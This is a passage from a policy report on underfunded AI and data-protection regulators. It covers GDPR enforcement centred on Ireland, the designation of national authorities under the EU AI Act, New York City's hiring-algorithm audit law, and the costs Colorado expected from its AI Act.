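The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule spares companies from 27 parallel investigations. But it also lets a company choose its regulator by choosing where to put its EU headquarters, and Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and many others chose Ireland. EDPB (2023) counted 1,436 draft decisions from May 2018 to early November 2023.

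| Lead authority | Draft decisions | Share of all drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 382 | 27% |
| Germany | 154 | 11% |
| Netherlands | 133 | 9% |
| Spain | 93 | 6% |
| France | 90 | 6% |
| Italy | 10 | 1% |

Ireland has a little over 1% of the EU's population, but its data protection authority launched more than a third of the 12,313 informal requests for help that authorities sent one another. An authority that receives a complaint with purely local effects can ask the lead authority to let it handle the case, and 54 of 107 such requests went to Ireland. One authority told the EDPB that the lead authority usually took a considerable time to give its view on these requests.

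This division of labour gives the country that pays for the regulator little incentive to fund it well. Irish taxpayers fund a regulator whose decisions protect around 450 million people, most of whom live elsewhere, while Ireland gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies the regulator supervises. Even a government that never interferes in a case can weaken the regulator by treating its budget like any other item, because Irish hospitals and schools will usually come first.

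How badly Ireland performed depends on what one counts. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, a figure the Irish regulator disputed. But by late 2023 Ireland had issued more than twice as many draft decisions as any other country. Both can be true because every draft counts equally, whether it concerns a settled complaint about one person's data or an investigation of Meta, and the ICCL was interested only in cases like Meta's.

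### Fines and growing budgets

The evidence against the GDPR's critics is the large fines that came later. The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, Instagram €405 million in 2022, Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. The fifth question about delegated duties is whether a failure has ever had a consequence, and by that test the GDPR is clearly not hollow.

Other countries' authorities can also correct a lead authority, as they did with the €1.2 billion fine. Ireland's draft decision ordered Meta to stop transferring Facebook users' personal data to the United States but did not include a fine. Several authorities objected, and the EDPB instructed Ireland to impose one. The inquiry had taken almost three years. Companies have challenged the largest fines in court, which takes more time and adds to the regulator's legal costs. According to Brave's research,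 summarised in ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*, some authorities hesitated to use their powers even where the wrongdoing was clear, because they couldn't afford to defend the decision.

Budgets have grown as well. *DPAs on the ground*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found that most authorities entered 2020 with their largest budget to date. Ireland's rose from about €12 million in 2018 to about €28 million in 2024. The IAPP also noted that almost all authorities have tasks outside the GDPR, such as supervising police databases or handling requests for government documents, so part of the extra money paid for other work.

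The number of new cross-border cases has been fairly steady. National authorities registered 414 in 2025, according to EDPB (2026), compared with an average of around 440 a year between 2018 and 2023. They also began 1,299 procedures related to the one-stop shop in 2025. These figures are only a rough measure of workload, because registration practices differ between countries and one entry can cover many complaints, but they suggest that the big cases are not slow because of a surge in new ones. An investigation of a large technology company needs investigators who understand its systems, and the authorities have had few of them. According to ITPro's report on the Brave research, only five of 28 authorities had more than ten technology specialists in 2020, while The Irish Times reported six.

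On this evidence, underfunding made GDPR enforcement slow and uneven, but it did not make the law ineffective. A company that broke the law had a fair chance of going years without consequences, and then a small chance of a very large penalty.

### What the procedural regulation changed

In October 2022 the EDPB sent the Commission a "wish list" of national procedures it wanted harmonised at EU level. The national authorities were cooperating under 27 sets of administrative law, which differed on basic points such as when a complaint was admissible and when a company could see its file. The Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted it in November 2025 as Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, and it applies from April 2027, four and a half years after the wish list.

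The regulation sets common rules on which complaints are admissible, so an authority in one country can't reject a complaint that an authority in another would accept. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues with the others early on, which should reveal disagreements before it finishes a draft. Complainants and companies gain a right to be heard. The lead authority normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Simple cases have a faster procedure with a 12-month limit.

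The deadlines are an improvement for complainants, who until now could wait years without any date to point to. But the regulation provides no money for the authorities. If an authority can complete 20 investigations a year and receives 30, its backlog will grow by ten cases a year even with a 15-month deadline, unless it investigates each case less thoroughly or settles more of them. Common procedures will save some staff time, but probably not the third per case needed to keep up.

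### Who supervises AI in each country

The AI Act has no one-stop shop for companies. A market surveillance authority supervises the AI systems on its national market, wherever the provider is based. If it finds that a system breaks the rules and the problem extends beyond the country's borders, it informs the Commission and the other countries. Those countries must follow its measures unless one of them or the Commission objects. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises many of the systems that large companies build on their own models, so the Irish bottleneck is unlikely to return in the same form.

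The AI Act has the opposite weakness, because every country needs people who can examine a hiring tool and each may hope that another will do it first. Marcelin cites researchers who expect the Act's mostly decentralised enforcement to be uneven across the EU.

EU member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the national authorities that deal with Brussels and the public, had entries for eight of the 27. A copy of the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* from that spring marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. The Future of Life Institute found in June that nine countries had designated both types of authority that the Act requires, twelve had done so in part or had a draft law, and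 six had designated neither. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies.

| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 8 of 27 countries | Contact points published by the Commission | Marcelin |
| June 2026 | 9 of 27 countries | Countries that had designated both a market surveillance and a notifying authority | Future of Life Institute |
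| September 2026 | 72 bodies in 30 countries | Individual bodies with a role under the Act, including those in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Cabas Arráiz |

The count of 72 bodies does not show that the gap closed over the summer, because one country can account for many bodies and one body can have several roles. The database records 99 roles for the 72 bodies, made up of 41 market surveillance authorities, 30 coordinating authorities and 28 notifying authorities. It also seems to count some bodies before their governments had formally appointed them. For example, it classes Austria, Belgium and Estonia as countries with a central AI authority, though none of them had appointed one by June. About a sixth of its entries lack a primary source such as a law or decree.

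The Commission's list has the opposite problem. In the spring it omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although national law in all four already named their authorities. Cabas Arráiz attributes such gaps to the time it takes to notify Brussels and update the lists. But the list included Latvia based on an authority that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a government report had only recommended.

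A country can therefore have a draft law, a law in force or a published notification, and the lists differ on which of these they count. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, bases its total on an EU list that seems to include regulators for every kind of product. Someone with a complaint needs an authority with the legal power to act on it, so the Institute's June count of nine countries is the best guide, although even that count is too high, as Denmark shows.

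### Spain, Germany, Ireland and Denmark

| Country | Who supervises | Legal position in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency, with sectoral regulators | Agency running since 2023; draft law still pending in June |
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Upper house cleared the law by early July |
| Ireland | 15 existing regulators | In force since 2025; central AI office planned for August |
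| Denmark | The Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the courts' administration | In force since August 2025 for the first rules; no supervisor for the transparency rules in August 2026 |

Spain created its dedicated AI agency before the EU adopted the AI Act. Such an agency can hire for AI skills from the start, and nobody can divert its staff to another regulator's backlog. But three years later the agency's legal position was still unsettled, because the law to complete the Spanish system, including a notifying authority, was only a draft.

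Germany chose a large existing agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, which already supervises telecommunications and energy networks and so has lawyers, engineers and experience of fining large companies. The cabinet adopted the draft law giving it the role only in February 2026, six months after the EU deadline, and the law then had to pass both houses of parliament. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in one agency and called for the agency to build up capable structures quickly. The association's members would gain business from stricter supervision, but its call for speed is fair, since the agency started its new job almost a year late.

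Ireland gave the work to regulators that already supervise banks, medicines, communications and other sectors. Euronews reported in September 2025 that the Irish government considered itself one of the few that were fully ready. An official who has inspected banks for ten years knows what a credit file should contain and whom to call, while a new AI agency would need years to learn this. But technical expertise is harder to spread across many regulators. If each of the 15 regulators needs two people who can test a machine-learning model, Ireland needs 30, while a central team of ten could probably serve them all. The planned AI office could employ such a team if it has the budget to do more than coordinate.

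Denmark was among the first countries to legislate, and its law took effect on the day of the EU deadline. That law covered the rules that applied first, chiefly the ban on certain uses of AI. The Act's transparency rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and publishers to label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the Danish ministry was still working out who would supervise compliance with these rules. The previous government's bill lapsed when Denmark held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

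The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, said that citizens who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri pointed out that companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority to advise them on what the rules mean. The lack of a regulator may suit companies that intend to break the law, but it leaves those that want to comply without that advice.

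### What happens to a complaint

A missing authority matters, for example, when a call centre uses software to infer employees' emotions from their voices. The AI Act has banned this at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee who finds out may complain to the market surveillance authority, which accepts complaints from anyone. The authority can then demand the provider's documents, data sets and source code, order the company to stop and impose a fine.

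In a country that hasn't named an authority to enforce the AI Act, the Act's bans still apply, but people have nowhere to send complaints and nobody can use the enforcement powers. The Act caps fines for banned uses at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but leaves member states to make the rules on penalties. Governments often put those rules in the same law that names the authority, so a country that is late passing it may lack both. Even after the law passes, a company could argue that the new authority can't punish earlier conduct.

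The employee has other options, which are good for some complaints. The software processes personal data, so the data protection authority can investigate under the GDPR, which covers much of the same conduct. If the provider sells the tool in other countries, an authority there could examine it and inform the rest of the EU. If the provider built it on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office might be responsible. The employee could also sue the employer, at their own expense and probably at some risk to their job.

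The options are worse for an unlabelled deepfake. The data protection authority can help if the video shows a real, identifiable person, but not if it shows an invented doctor recommending a diet pill. Another country's authority would have little reason to act on an advertisement in Danish. The AI Office might look into the company whose tool made the video, but probably not the local firm that published it without a label.

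The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a government that has failed to designate an authority. Such cases end in the EU's highest court and can lead to fines for the member state, so they put pressure on governments. But they take years and give nothing to the person who complained. Where no authority has been designated, nobody checks whether the duty is met. A few lines of national law would fix that, but making the new authority capable will take longer.

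### Competition for specialists

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told a conference in May 2025 that most member states were "almost broke". Riley (2025), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, reports his view that countries were losing the technical staff they needed to companies that paid far more, and that authorities would need at least two or three years to build capacity. That would make them ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the earliest. The rules for hiring and credit systems have been postponed to December 2027, so by this estimate they will begin at roughly the time authorities could first be ready.

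Zenner also doubted that governments would want to enforce the Act. Many are investing in AI companies in the hope of economic growth, and he thought that even countries with sound finances might be reluctant to act against the firms they support. Such reluctance would be more troubling than a lack of money, because a growing economy wouldn't remove it. But it would apply mostly to domestic companies, and a national authority may be willing to pursue a foreign provider.

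National authorities also compete for specialists with the AI Office and the notified bodies, but they need different skills from the AI Office. An inspector who checks a recruitment tool has to understand test data, error rates and employment law, but doesn't need to know how to test whether a frontier model would help someone build weapons. Statisticians and data scientists can learn this work, and universities train many of them. The national shortage is therefore easier to fix than the AI Office's, provided that governments open the posts.

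Data protection authorities are an obvious place to find such people, but several interviewees told FRA that they too were mostly unready to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. The agency recommended giving them extra money, staff and technology for any new task under the AI Act. The Act has since assigned them, or bodies with equal independence, some of its hardest cases, including high-risk systems used by police and border authorities. FRA's interviewees already found it difficult to investigate public administrations, some of which national law exempts from parts of the GDPR for reasons such as national security.

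### New powers for rights bodies on old budgets

The AI Act also gives new powers to existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, ombudsmen and data protection authorities. They may request the documents that providers and deployers must keep for the high-risk uses in Annex III. If the documents aren't enough to show whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

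All 27 member states have named these bodies, a much better record than for the market surveillance authorities, but the lists vary widely in length. Austria named 19 and Belgium, Germany and Spain 20 each, while Hungary and Latvia named one each. Every country has probably done this because naming an existing body costs a government nothing.

*More resources needed for AI regulators* (Law Society Gazette, 2025) reports that the ICCL asked Ireland's nine bodies in 2025 what resources they had received for the new work. Seven replied, and none had received anything extra or been told to expect it soon. The government had told some of them that it did not intend to provide any. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL said that, as far as the group knew, only the data protection authority had the necessary technical knowledge of AI. The survey took place a year before the powers were due to begin, so later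 budgets may have provided more. It still shows a clear example of an unfunded mandate in the EU's AI rules, because the seven bodies had been given a legal task they had not asked for and no extra resources to do it.

The lack of money does limited harm for now, because the duties to produce most of these documents don't start until December 2027. Market surveillance authorities will then also receive the fundamental-rights assessments that public bodies and some companies must make. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, open until 15 January 2027, on a template for these assessments. A good template would make the assessments quicker to write and compare, but officials would still have to read them. If a country received 2,000 in the first year and an official spent half a day on each, this would take 1,000 working days, or the work of four to five full-time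 staff. An authority with ten inspectors would have to give up almost half of its inspections to read them all, or file them unread.

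## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has enforced its rules for hiring software since July 2023, while the EU's will not begin until December 2027. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. It covers jobs at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. An employer that uses an automated tool to decide whom to hire or promote has three duties.

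1. It must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias at least once a year.
2. It must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
3. It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The employer doesn't have to offer candidates another way to apply. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day.

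The City Council left most of the detail to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which normally handles issues like misleading prices and workers' rights. The department therefore had to write the test as well as enforce it. It went through two drafts and postponed enforcement twice before it published the final rules in April 2023.

### How the impact ratio works

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bases the audit on a number called the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then compares it with the highest rate:

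impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants, 100 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It advances 50 people from each of the first three groups and 35 Black women.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
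| Women | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| White applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| White men, white women and Black men (each) | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The lowest ratio by sex or race alone is 0.85. The rules also require ratios for combined categories, and in these Black women advance at 70% of the rate of everyone else.

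Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Colorado's original AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

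The impact ratio is easier to check than the "appropriate" accuracy in the EU's AI Act, because two auditors with the same data would get the same number. But it can miss large disparities among the top scorers. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, the ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men.

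Pooled data can also hide bias. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several companies using the same tool, as long as the employer contributed its own data or is new to the tool. The companies do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. If a tool favoured white applicants for management jobs and Black applicants for warehouse jobs, the combined data could show no racial bias. A Stanford study described in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling data across different jobs is one way this could happen.

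The auditor must not have helped build the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and the client pays for the audit, as it does with Europe's notified bodies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers mostly rent these tools, so they often cannot show the auditor the model or its training data. An auditor can calculate a ratio from the outcomes alone, but would need more to explain a low one.

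### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. A score shown to a recruiter beside every application may therefore not be covered, though most people would probably say it substantially assists the decision.

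For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and an interview and work experience count for 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, it no longer needs an audit or a notice, although the score could still decide who gets the job. The law still applies if the employer uses the score to reject people before the interview, because it is then relying on the score alone.

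Tools that search a CV database or invite people to apply are also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

DCWP said it changed the definition in its second draft "to ensure greater focus", but it widened another part, on what counts as machine learning, in the final version. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that civil rights and worker advocates thought the law was weak from the start and that the city then watered it down further.

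A narrow definition can be easier to enforce if outsiders can see whether it applies. They can't see whether New York's applies, because the weight an employer gives to a score depends on its internal procedures and on what its recruiters do. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must document its reasons and register the system. New York employers make a similar judgement without having to file anything.

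### The department's resources

Local Law 144 was an unfunded mandate within a single city government. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to address this. She did not say how many of her staff worked on the law. The department got advice from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, met with employers, auditors and civil rights groups, and took what she called an education-first approach.

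DCWP mostly waits for complaints, which people can make online or through 311, the city's general helpline. It asks them for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and the violation they suspect. Complaints of discrimination go instead to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Accounts differ on whether DCWP could do more on its own initiative. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, describes DCWP as having no proactive investigatory powers. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors take the opposite view: the law allows proactive enforcement, but DCWP rarely uses it. DCWP has reviewed published audits without waiting for complaints, so it clearly can examine what employers post, but it is less clear whether it can demand answers from an employer that has posted nothing.

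### The 2024 study of 391 employers

The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), which trained 155 students in a Cornell class to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The study drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

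| Employers | Number | Bias audits found | Notices found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some audits were in website footers and others in lists of frequently asked questions. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

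The researchers could not conclude that a missing audit was a violation. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be breaking the law, either because it had never heard of the law or because it had decided to keep a bad result private. An employer with a missing notice might have sent it by email. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

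Nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a suspiciously low number. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The audits also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small. The rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous applicants.

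An employer whose audit has a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The researchers estimated the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger federal discrimination case. They could not prove that employers were withholding bad audits, but the pattern they found is consistent with it.

The study covered the first four months of enforcement and employers that mostly hire graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Another count, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. There were some signs that the law had an effect, as one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring algorithms for jobs in New York. The researchers thought the law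 was most likely to work by making employers consider what their software does.

### The state Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

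The State Comptroller's auditors rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the bias auditors' independence, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated them, so some may not be violations. The sample also came from lists of companies that had published an audit, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it left out every employer that had published nothing. The most serious violations are likely to be among those employers.

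Lack of money does not fully explain the gap. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement to get technical help from the Office of Technology and Innovation. According to DLA Piper, it used neither when it judged these companies. Using them would have taken staff time, but far less than building its own expertise. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department did not consistently ask for help even when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

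The Comptroller's team also tested the 311 helpline by calling with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a technology company's blog post, reports that three of 12 calls were routed correctly. Timko and Schmidt add that the helpline often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The sample is small, but nine misrouted calls out of 12 clearly indicate a problem with the helpline.

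Misrouted calls probably explain only part of why DCWP received so few complaints about hiring tools. According to the technology company's post, it received two in two years. If the helpline had lost three of every four complaints, the true number would have been about eight, still tiny for a city with millions of workers.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, it accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, and closer checks of bias audits with the help of the technology office. It wholly or partly rejected the recommendations to study why so few people complain, look for violations beyond complaints, and fully investigate the potential violations that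 the Comptroller's team had found, although this work was the most likely to produce evidence of non-compliance.

### The case for waiting for complaints

Relying on complaints often makes sense for a small agency. It costs little, spares law-abiding companies from inspections, and directs staff to where someone has noticed harm. It suits much of DCWP's other work, because a customer who can't cancel a subscription knows there is a problem and can name the company. DCWP received no new money for Local Law 144, so any staff who went looking for unaudited algorithms would have had to stop working on such cases.

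A rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection. To file the complaint DCWP asks for, the applicant would need to know that the employer used a tool and what it was called. To judge whether the employer broke the law, they would also need to know how much weight the employer gave the tool's score. The notice is supposed to provide some of this information, but an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one. An employer that sends a notice but forgets to publish its audit is therefore easier to catch than one that does neither.

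Applicants who successfully complain about a missing audit still don't learn whether the tool treated them unfairly. To find out, they would need the results for everyone who applied, which only the employer and the vendor have.

Wright and colleagues proposed two changes that would make violations easier to see. The law could cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it, and employers could file their audits in a standard format in one public register. DCWP could then compare the register with a list of large employers and ask those that had not filed to explain why. It could also save time by checking vendors' audits, because several employers often rely on the same one. The 18 audits the students found included only 13 different reports.

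### Changes in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

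Levine's department has also shown that it doesn't need to wait for complaints. In one week of February 2026, as part of a campaign against employment agencies that exploit job seekers, DCWP (2026) inspected agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. It could also write to large employers and ask whether they use software to score applicants. If each reply took an hour to read, 1,000 replies would keep one official busy for about six months. Some employers would give evasive answers, but making a false statement to a regulator is a bigger risk for a company than failing to post required information online.

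There is less evidence of change on Local Law 144 itself. The blog post that reports the two complaints also claims that DCWP issued its first real penalties under the law in late 2025, but it names no employer or amount. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation was still discussing what would happen if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered only the 2023 rules and guidance. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws when he set out the city's AI strategy in the autumn. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff will help with Local Law 144 only if the department also gives up the policy it defended in December 2025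 and starts looking for employers that have published nothing.

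## Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's first AI law was much broader than New York City's rules for hiring software. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services and public benefits. It made Colorado the first American state with a comprehensive AI law. The legislature postponed it once, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody knows how well it would have worked, but state officials recorded in detail what they expected it to cost and how little money they set aside.

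### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI that made a consequential decision about a person or was a substantial factor in one. Companies that developed these systems and organisations that deployed them had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability.

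Developers had less to do than deployers. They had to give deployers information about a system's purpose, training data and limitations, and tell the attorney general about credible reports of discrimination.

1. Run a risk management programme.
2. Assess each system's impact every year, and again after a substantial change.
3. Publish a statement about the systems they used and how they managed the risks.
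4. Tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in a decision about them.
5. After a decision that went against someone, explain the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

A company that met these requirements gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to rebut.

### What "reasonable care" left open

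In American negligence law, judges and juries decide whether someone took reasonable care by asking what a careful person would have done. That works best when there are many past cases. A lender in 2026 would have had no cases showing what gap in approval rates between two groups was too large, or how to measure it. The attorney general could have written rules on impact assessments, risk programmes and the presumption of reasonable care, but didn't have to. If the office had been too busy to write them, companies would have had only the statute to guide them.

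The legislature also relied on outside frameworks. A company had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation, for example through internal review, and otherwise complied with recognised guidance on AI risk. The law named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Using these frameworks cost the state nothing and suited large firms that already followed them. But NIST wrote its framework as voluntary advice on organising risk management, with no test for compliance, so lawyers could easily disagree about whether a company had complied. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the EU AI Act's quality management duty.

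Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the public statement. According to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's *Colorado Passes Legislation to Regulate Use of AI in Consequential Decision Making*, the exemption applied only if the deployer did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer supplied. A letting agency with 30 staff could have bought tenant-screening software under this exemption, but would have lost it by training the software on data about its past tenants. Exempt firms still had to use reasonable care, send notices and offer appeals.

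### What the state expected to pay

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 24-205 Final Fiscal Note* (2024), a nonpartisan estimate of the bill's cost, concluded that the AI law required no appropriation. The attorney general's department would review and investigate complaints as its existing resources allowed. The analysts assumed that companies would obey the law, so few cases would reach court. That assumption is circular, because whether companies obey depends partly on whether they expect enforcement.

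The Judicial Department, which runs the probation service as well as the courts, disagreed and asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions for the first year, mostly in probation. It read the law as covering any work that a computer did without a human, while the analysts thought the law was narrower and would give agencies time to make budget requests later.

The department's caseload system gives people on probation a risk score. In 2025 the legislature's budget committee accepted that the law might cover this system and gave the department half a position instead of the seven it had requested. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), no other agency had received dedicated money by that September. Meanwhile, software companies had built generative AI into products that agencies already used, and the state's Office of Information Technology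 was cataloguing these products.

| When | What the estimate covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | The 2024 law, all state agencies, by legislative analysts | No appropriation |
| August 2024 | The 2024 law, Judicial Department's own figure | $673,957 in the first year |
| August 2025 | The 2024 law, state agencies, from a state presentation | $2.5 million to $5 million |
| August 2025 | A proposed replacement, for the IT office and Judicial Department only | At least $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year |

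The higher estimate for the replacement bill is not a guide to what the 2024 law would have cost, because the bill covered more systems and would have required agencies to tell each affected person which 20 personal characteristics had influenced a decision. But the bill's first fiscal note, by Colorado Legislative Council Staff, does show how much staff time appeals can take. The note assumed that the probation system would affect 71,000 people a year and that 10% would challenge its findings. At 90 minutes each, those challenges alone would have required six full-time employees.

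In Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*, the governor's office defended the lack of funding in 2024, explaining that legislators would not normally fund a law that was two budget years away. That is a fair account of budget practice, but the practice also let legislators vote for the law without weighing its cost against schools or health care. The bill's House sponsor, Brianna Titone, said she was stunned by the $2.5–5 million estimate because she remembered the fiscal note that had put the cost at zero.

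None of these fiscal notes estimated the cost to cities, counties and school districts as users of AI. The 2024 note considered local government only because district attorneys might receive complaints. The first note on the replacement bill acknowledged that local governments and school districts would have costs, but there was no time to estimate them. Another bill in the same session would have repealed most of the duties, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) expected local costs to fall to the extent that local bodies used covered systems. A school district that used software to choose pupils for a selective programme could have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and most districts have too many employees for the small-deployer exemption.

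### Colorado's statute on unfunded mandates

On paper, Colorado protects its local governments from unfunded mandates better than Congress protects the states. Under a 1991 statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a new state mandate is optional for a local government unless the state reimburses its cost. Mandates include reporting, planning and record-keeping requirements, and school districts count as local governments. The statute doesn't cover state agencies or private companies, so most deployers under the AI law could not have used it.

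A city might have argued that impact assessments for its benefits software were an unfunded mandate. The state could reply that the city chose to use AI. The unfunded mandate statute exempts requirements that result from a local government's own choice, and buying the software would probably count as one. The city's case would be stronger if its supplier had added AI to a system the city already depended on.

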